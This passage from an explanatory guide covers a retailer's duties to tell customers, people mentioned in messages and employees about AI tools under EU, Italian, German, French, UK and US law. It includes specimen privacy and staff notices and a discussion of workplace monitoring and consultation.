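In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its AI system for drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still required human help. The case is not a precedent for privacy notices, because it concerned securities law and Presto had exaggerated the role of the AI rather than the role of people. However, an investigator could expose a false promise of human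 review with similar evidence, by comparing the promise with how often people actually stepped in.

The retailer should promise only what it can show. "An employee checks every reply about refunds or damage" is narrower than a promise to "always" check replies, but more useful to a customer waiting for a refund. Even this promise depends on a filter that finds those messages, so the retailer should check its monthly sample for any the filter missed. If the filter often misses them, the retailer should reword the notice or get a better filter.

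### When do existing customers need a fresh notice?

A new purpose is the clearest case. Ireland's regulator, in the Data Protection Commission's *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, confirms that a company must inform people before it processes their data for another purpose. For other changes, the National Law Review points out that the GDPR doesn't specify when or how to announce them, and that the Working Party's draft tells companies to consider the circumstances. A reasonable approach for the retailer would be:

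| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates its model, and every statement in the notice remains true | Nothing |
| A new vendor does the same task in the same country | Update the notice before the switch |
| An AI tool starts to draft replies that employees used to write | Update the notice and add a line to the next emails |
| Chats start to go to a vendor outside the EU and UK | Update the notice first and show the change when a customer opens the chat |
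| The retailer wants to train a model on old chats | Contact the customers concerned before training starts |
| The chatbot starts to refuse refunds without an employee | Tell customers before they make a claim, and explain the logic if the refusals are significant decisions |

If people would object to a change, updating the privacy notice without telling them is of little use. In February 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms so it can use existing data for AI. A short email with the subject "We plan to train our chatbot on past chats" would be much better than a new date at the bottom of the privacy page. The email should explain how to object and give people enough time to do so.

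### People who are only mentioned

Customers write about other people. One might ask the retailer to leave a sofa with "Mrs Lee at number 12", and another might complain that a courier's driver was rude. The AI tool processes what the customers wrote about Mrs Lee and the driver, neither of whom has seen the retailer's notice.

Article 14 normally gives the retailer up to a month to inform such people. The deadline is earlier if the retailer contacts them or discloses their data to another recipient before then. Read literally, the disclosure rule could require notice as soon as the email reaches the AI vendor, since a processor also counts as a recipient.

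The retailer doesn't have to inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The main examples in Article 14 are archiving, research and statistics, so an ordinary business shouldn't assume that the exception covers every case. It fits Mrs Lee's case well, though, because the retailer may have no email address for her, and looking one up would mean collecting more data about her just to tell her that it had her name.

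The driver's case is different if the retailer opens a file on the complaint, because the driver could lose work over the accusation and the courier company can easily pass on a message. The retailer should tell the driver what it has recorded and where the information came from, unless the courier company has already done so.

For everyone else, the retailer can add this clause to its public notice: "When a customer or colleague mentions you in a message or meeting, our AI tools process what they said about you, usually your name, contact details and part in a delivery or task. You have the same rights as our customers." The retailer can also reduce the problem by deleting unneeded names before a summary goes into a permanent file.

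### Short and full versions

Customers are unlikely to read several clauses about AI before asking a simple question, such as where a sofa is. The Working Party recommends layered notices, in which people see a short text first and can go straight to the part of the full notice that interests them. It also says that every page of a website should have a clearly visible link to the notice, and that information in an app should never be more than "two taps away".

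The short version should contain whatever would surprise people or might change what they do:

| Where people see it | Specimen short version |
|---|---|
| Meeting invitation | "We plan to record this meeting, and an AI tool will summarise it. Please tell me if you object. [Privacy details]" |
| Contact form | "An AI tool will read your message and draft our reply. [Privacy details]" |
| Chat window, below the interaction notice | "We store this chat for 30 days, and staff may read it. We don't use it to train AI. [Privacy details]" |
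| Telephone | "We record this call and delete the recording after 30 days. To hear more about your privacy, press two." |

The chat text uses "may" because only a random sample of chats is read, and the full clause explains this. Each link should open the relevant clause, not the top of a long page. The short version must also match the full one, because customers can't rely on either if the chat window gives 30 days and the notice gives 90.

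The Working Party suggests testing notices on panels of users. The retailer could show the chat text to ten customers and ask them who can read their chats, how long the retailer keeps them and whether anyone uses them to train AI. If several get an answer wrong, the retailer should rewrite the text, even if a lawyer has approved it.

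## What should employees be told?

The furniture retailer's employees both use its AI tools and appear in the data the tools collect, so a list of permitted tools is not enough. As users, they need to know which tools the company allows, what they may enter, what they must check and who is responsible for mistakes. As data subjects, they need to know whether the software records their meetings or keeps their prompts (the instructions they type), who reads these records, and whether the records can affect an appraisal or a disciplinary case.

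### What EU law requires

EU law has no general duty to tell employees about every AI tool at work. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with AI, but it seldom helps employees. The European Commission says this duty doesn't cover transcription tools, and it exempts internal assistants only if staff are trained. The retailer could hardly rely on that exemption if it let untrained seasonal workers ask an HR chatbot about their holidays. The chatbot's provider usually can't see who has had training, so a permanent "AI" label is the safer design.

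Data protection law requires that employees get a privacy notice about recordings and logs that identify them, whether or not they also need an interaction notice.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty starts on 2 December 2027. *Con l’Intelligenza Artificiale, il lavoro è più esposto* (2026), from the Italian regional news site Informamolise, warns that the AI omnibus could leave workers less protected. The delay changes little for low-risk tools, such as those that only summarise meetings or draft letters, because Article 26(7) never covered them.

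The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and telling staff about the system does not lift the ban. If the retailer's meeting assistant can score how engaged or irritable each speaker sounds, the retailer must leave that feature off. The ban does not cover a score based only on the words in a transcript, but using that score to evaluate staff could make the system high-risk.

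### How far does Italy's duty to inform workers go?

The AI Act lets member states give workers more protection than it does, and Italy has done so. Article 11 of its Law 132/2025 requires employers to inform workers about AI "in the cases and manner" of an older rule, Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997. That rule covers systems whose output is relevant to hiring, managing or dismissing people, assigning tasks, or monitoring and evaluating their work. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the duty too broadly, as one to inform employees whenever a company deploys AI in work processes.

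It is less clear whether the duty applies when a person takes part in the process. In 2023 the legislature limited Article 1-bis to "fully" automated systems. *Uso di intelligenza artificiale e informativa a dipendenti e sindacato* (Ryolo and Manfredini, 2026) argues that AI tools need the notice even if they are not fully automated. Without this reading, Article 11 would add very little to Article 1-bis. The narrower reading is closer to the wording, because Article 11 adopts the "cases" in Article 1-bis as well as its procedure. An employer can avoid the dispute by giving the notice anyway.

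On either reading, a summary that only reminds people what they agreed probably needs no Article 11 notice. If the assistant started to decide who should do each task, the broader reading would require one. A short email wouldn't be enough, because the notice must be in writing, in a structured and machine-readable format, and must cover:

- the aspects of employment that the AI affects, and its purpose
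- how the system works, including its logic
- the kinds of data and main parameters used to program or train it
- human controls, ways to correct errors and the person responsible for quality
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, how the employer measures them, and whether those measures could discriminate

Employees can ask for more information, and the employer must answer in writing within 30 days. The employer must also give at least 24 hours' notice of changes that affect working conditions. Falasca, in *Use of Ai in the company with an obligation of transparency*, says the unions must also receive a copy. Ryolo and Manfredini call this the prevailing opinion, since Article 11 mentions only the worker. The fine for failing to inform workers is €100 to €750 a month, or €1,000 to €5,000 if the breach affects more than ten of them.

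In Italy, a stricter rule applies to tools that let an employer monitor staff remotely. Under Article 4 of the Workers' Statute, the employer needs an organisational, safety or security reason and, before using the tool, an agreement with union representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate. Breaches can lead to criminal penalties. The rule exempts tools that employees use to do their work. The retailer's reply tool might be exempt because employees write with it, but the exemption is much harder to claim for a record of how fast each person approves drafts.

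Law 132/2025 also has a provision that applies more readily to low-risk tools. Article 4, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, requires information about data processing by AI to be in plain language, so that users can understand the risks and their right to object.

Under Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October, employers must tell staff about AI systems that affect decisions about them, and an employee can ask how much AI influenced a decision, according to *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* in NT+ Lavoro, from the publisher of the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

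According to Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026), final decisions on appraisals, discipline and dismissal can't rest solely on automated processing, even if the employee consents, and a decision that breaks this rule is void. DLA Piper's *Italy approves draft AI decrees* described a similar rule in the June draft. Coinlabs is a finance and cryptocurrency site that warns that its articles may be AI-generated, so employers should check the decree itself.

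Coinlabs also reports a duty to assess the risks of AI that affects the organisation, pace or methods of work, and to train employees about those risks. This duty could cover the retailer's reply tool, which changes how employees work even though it makes no decisions about them.

### Works councils in Germany and France

German employees have a say through their works council, an elected body that represents them within the company. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to software that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer must also inform the council in good time when it plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert to assess it.

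In January 2024, the labour court in Hamburg refused a group works council's request to make a company block ChatGPT and withdraw its guidelines for using it. The company had allowed employees to use ChatGPT in their browsers, through private accounts and at their own expense. The court held that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, over which the council had no right of co-determination, and that the company couldn't monitor anyone through accounts it couldn't see.

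The ruling is only a first-instance decision, and it would be a bad reason to prefer private accounts, because an employer that can't see the prompts can't control what happens to the customer data in them. The retailer's own tools run on company accounts and record names and times, so a German works council would almost certainly have a right of co-determination over them.

In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must consult its works council, the *comité social et économique*, before it introduces new technology. The council gives an opinion but has no veto. In February 2025, the court in Nanterre ruled against a company that had begun a "pilot" of several AI tools before its council had given an opinion. The court treated the pilot as actual use because employees were already working with the tools. It suspended the tools until the consultation was over and awarded the council €5,000.

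### Monitoring rules elsewhere, and what the EU may add

UK data protection law limits secret monitoring, though it gives employees no veto. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO expects employers to explain what they monitor, how and why, and advises them to seek the views of workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to. Covert monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. The guidance applies to any logs the retailer uses to check on individuals, including prompt logs.

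In the US, New York requires private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post the notice at work. A company that monitors employees' AI prompts should assume that this law applies, however harmless the tool, because the prompts are sent over the internet. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. That law would cover AI summaries used to choose whom to promote, but not those used as reminders.

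The EU has no general law for employees on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or evaluate workers. Its directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, protects people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers, including rights to information and consultation. The Commission had planned a "Quality Jobs Act" for the end of 2026 that might include some of these rules. Even if it keeps to this schedule, the Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the retailer shouldn't wait for it.

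### Why employees hide their use of AI

Rules about approved tools accomplish little if employees quietly use others. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among the employees, 57% admitted to concealing their use of AI, for example by presenting its output as their own work, and 48% said they had put company information into public AI tools. Only about 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Concealment and sharing of company information could be more common than these figures suggest, because people may be reluctant to admit to them even in an anonymous survey.

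A Microsoft survey of about 2,000 UK employees, published in October 2025, found that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so weekly. Asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools from their private lives, and 28% said their employer provided no approved alternative. Microsoft sells approved alternatives, so it stood to benefit from this result. Still, the answers suggest that many employees were looking for a convenient tool rather than trying to defy their employer.

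Monitoring can give employees another reason to hide AI use or avoid it. In a 2025 field experiment, the economist David Almog hired 450 remote workers in the US to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on AI. They feared that relying on AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. The task was short and the workers were new to the employer, so the effect in a permanent job could be smaller or larger. But the result fits the finding that people lose trust in colleagues who admit to using AI.

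None of this research shows which policy reduces concealment. The most plausible remedy is to give employees a good approved tool, answer requests for other tools quickly, and promise that nobody will suffer for using approved tools. A ban without an alternative would not help the 28%. The retailer could test its policy by surveying staff anonymously, before the policy starts and three months later, about which tools they used in the past week.

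Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, has adopted suitable measures for its own staff. It keeps an inventory of approved AI systems that every employee can see, and trains people before they use one. Employees who circulate AI-generated material internally must say that they used AI and how much of the content it generated. Requiring this of everyone might make disclosure less embarrassing, because using AI would no longer look like a personal failing. For systems the AEPD runs itself, its logs should record the uses, types of user and stated purposes without unnecessarily keeping the generated content.

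### Consultation, notice and the freedom to refuse

A notice after the purchase is quick and may be all the law requires for a low-risk tool. But employees then learn about a problem only after the company has signed a contract. The people who attend meetings know which ones involve health, pay or conflict, but the manager who buys the software may not. In a 2022 OECD survey of 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, those whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their work. This doesn't prove that consultation made them more positive, because employers that consult may also treat staff better in other ways.

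The retailer could consult staff on the questions that matter most to them: what is recorded, who reads it and whether it can affect their careers. It could announce smaller changes by notice, since consulting 200 people about every software update would waste time. Where a works council has a right to be involved, the retailer has to follow the legal procedure instead.

**Can employees freely refuse?** A manager who starts a meeting with "Does anyone mind if I record this?" will seldom hear an objection. An employee would have to speak up in front of colleagues, perhaps to the person who decides on their promotion, and might seem to have something to hide. EU data protection authorities have long considered employees' consent unreliable for this reason. The retailer instead relies on its legitimate interest in accurate records. This gives employees a right to object, but that right is of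 little use if they are afraid to exercise it.

A deaf employee may depend on a transcript, and a part-time employee may need the summary to keep up. Giving every participant an unconditional veto over transcription would put these employees at a disadvantage. The retailer can reduce the conflict by turning transcription off by default, never using it for sensitive meetings, and letting people object privately to someone other than the organiser. If a deaf employee needs captions at a meeting that someone else doesn't want recorded, the software may be able to show live captions without saving them. Otherwise, the retailer should provide access another way, such as by hiring a professional captioner.

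### A specimen staff notice

This notice covers the meeting assistant and the tool that drafts replies. The left column contains the full one-page notice. Its names, time periods and promises are invented, but the retailer must be able to keep each promise.

| Staff notice: AI in meetings and customer emails | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| **When you use AI** | |
| "You may use Example Notes for meeting summaries and Example Mail for replies to customers. To request another tool, write to IT. You will get an answer within five working days." | It names the permitted tools. A quick answer gives people less reason to use an unapproved one. |
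| "Never put company or customer information into a private AI account." | The company can't control what happens to data there. |
| "Don't record meetings about health, pay, complaints or discipline. Don't type passwords or health details into either tool." | Employees can follow a list of examples more easily than a ban on "sensitive data". |
| "Before you file a summary or send it to someone who was absent, check names, tasks and dates, and add anything important that is missing." | It covers the errors that absent colleagues can't spot, including omissions. |
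| "Check replies about refunds or damage against the order and our returns policy before you send them. The AI system sends other replies itself." | It says which replies need a check, and against what. It also matches what the retailer tells its customers. |
| "If a mistake gets through, tell your team leader the same day. The company answers to the customer. We won't discipline you for an honest mistake." | Early reports limit the harm, and people who fear punishment may not make them. |
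| **What AI records about you** | |
| "Example Notes records what you say and writes a summary. Participants can read the summary. We delete the recording and transcript after 30 days and the summary after one year." | Employees learn what exists, who sees it and for how long. |
| "Both tools store your prompts for 30 days. Example Mail also stores each draft, the reply sent, your name, and when you opened and sent it, for 90 days." | "We may log activity" would hide the fact that the company can measure how long each person takes. |
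| "Only the quality manager can read the prompts and the Example Mail records, to fix faults and to find replies that nobody could have read before sending. The quality manager sometimes adds test drafts with known mistakes." | Checking for careless approvals is monitoring, so staff should know about it and about the tests. |
| "We don't use any of this for appraisals, pay or rankings. We use it in a disciplinary case only if we suspect serious misconduct, and we show you the evidence." | A promise never to use the records in a disciplinary case would be false if the company would use them against an employee who stole customer data. |
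| "You can object to a recording before or during a meeting. Write to privacy@furniture.example. We will turn the recording off without naming you, and you don't have to give a reason." | Employees don't have to confront their manager. The GDPR lets a company ask for reasons, but asking would discourage people. |
| "We discussed this notice with staff representatives on 3 November 2026. We will write to you before we change it. [Full privacy notice]" | The date shows that a discussion took place. The full notice gives the legal basis, the vendors' locations and people's other rights. |

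In a meeting of three people, the promise not to name an objector may not keep that person anonymous. The retailer can protect people better in meetings that small by leaving the tool off unless someone has asked for it in advance.

The rules on checking are fair only if employees have time to follow them. The AEPD's monitoring plan includes checking whether AI has led to overwork or taken away people's tasks without giving them new ones. The retailer could ask its customer service staff about both every few months.

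Some countries will require more than this page. A German works agreement might ban the record of opening times, and an Italian employer may need a union agreement before keeping one. The page would also be too short for the Italian Article 11 notice if the tools affected decisions about staff.

### If the summaries later count in appraisals

The retailer promised in its notice that summaries won't affect appraisals, so it can't start using them that way just by changing a sentence in the notice. It first has to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one under the GDPR, which would be hard to argue after an explicit promise. Employees spoke freely in those meetings because they relied on the promise, so old summaries should stay out of appraisals. The retailer could use summaries of meetings held after an announced date, once it has a legal basis for the new use and has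 assessed the risks.

The employer must also inform employees before the new use begins, and in Germany it would need the works council's agreement to the new purpose. If the assistant itself evaluates employees, its use becomes high-risk, so Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act would apply from December 2027. In Italy, the employer would probably have to give the full written notice, and a person with real authority would have to make the final decision.

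At least four lines of the notice would need new wording:

| Current promise | Wording for the new use |
|---|---|
| Summaries don't affect appraisals | "From 1 March 2027, your manager may use summaries of project meetings as evidence in your appraisal. Earlier summaries don't count. Your manager, not the AI tool, decides your rating." |
| Participants check a summary before filing it | "You have ten working days to correct what a summary attributes to you. We keep your correction with it." |
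| The company deletes the transcript after 30 days and the summary after one year | "If you dispute a summary, we keep the relevant part of the transcript until we have settled the dispute. We delete the summary once your appraisal is final and the time to challenge it is over." |
| Employees can object to a recording | "If you object, we won't hold it against you. You can show your work in other ways, such as finished projects." |

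The change could also make the summaries worse. Employees who know that a missed deadline will appear in their appraisal have a reason to promise less in meetings, or to agree on tasks outside them. People who speak often would leave more evidence of their work than quiet colleagues who do just as much. A better option is to let each employee choose a few summaries, along with other work, to support their own appraisal. Managers would get some of the same evidence without the retailer using every meeting to assess employees.
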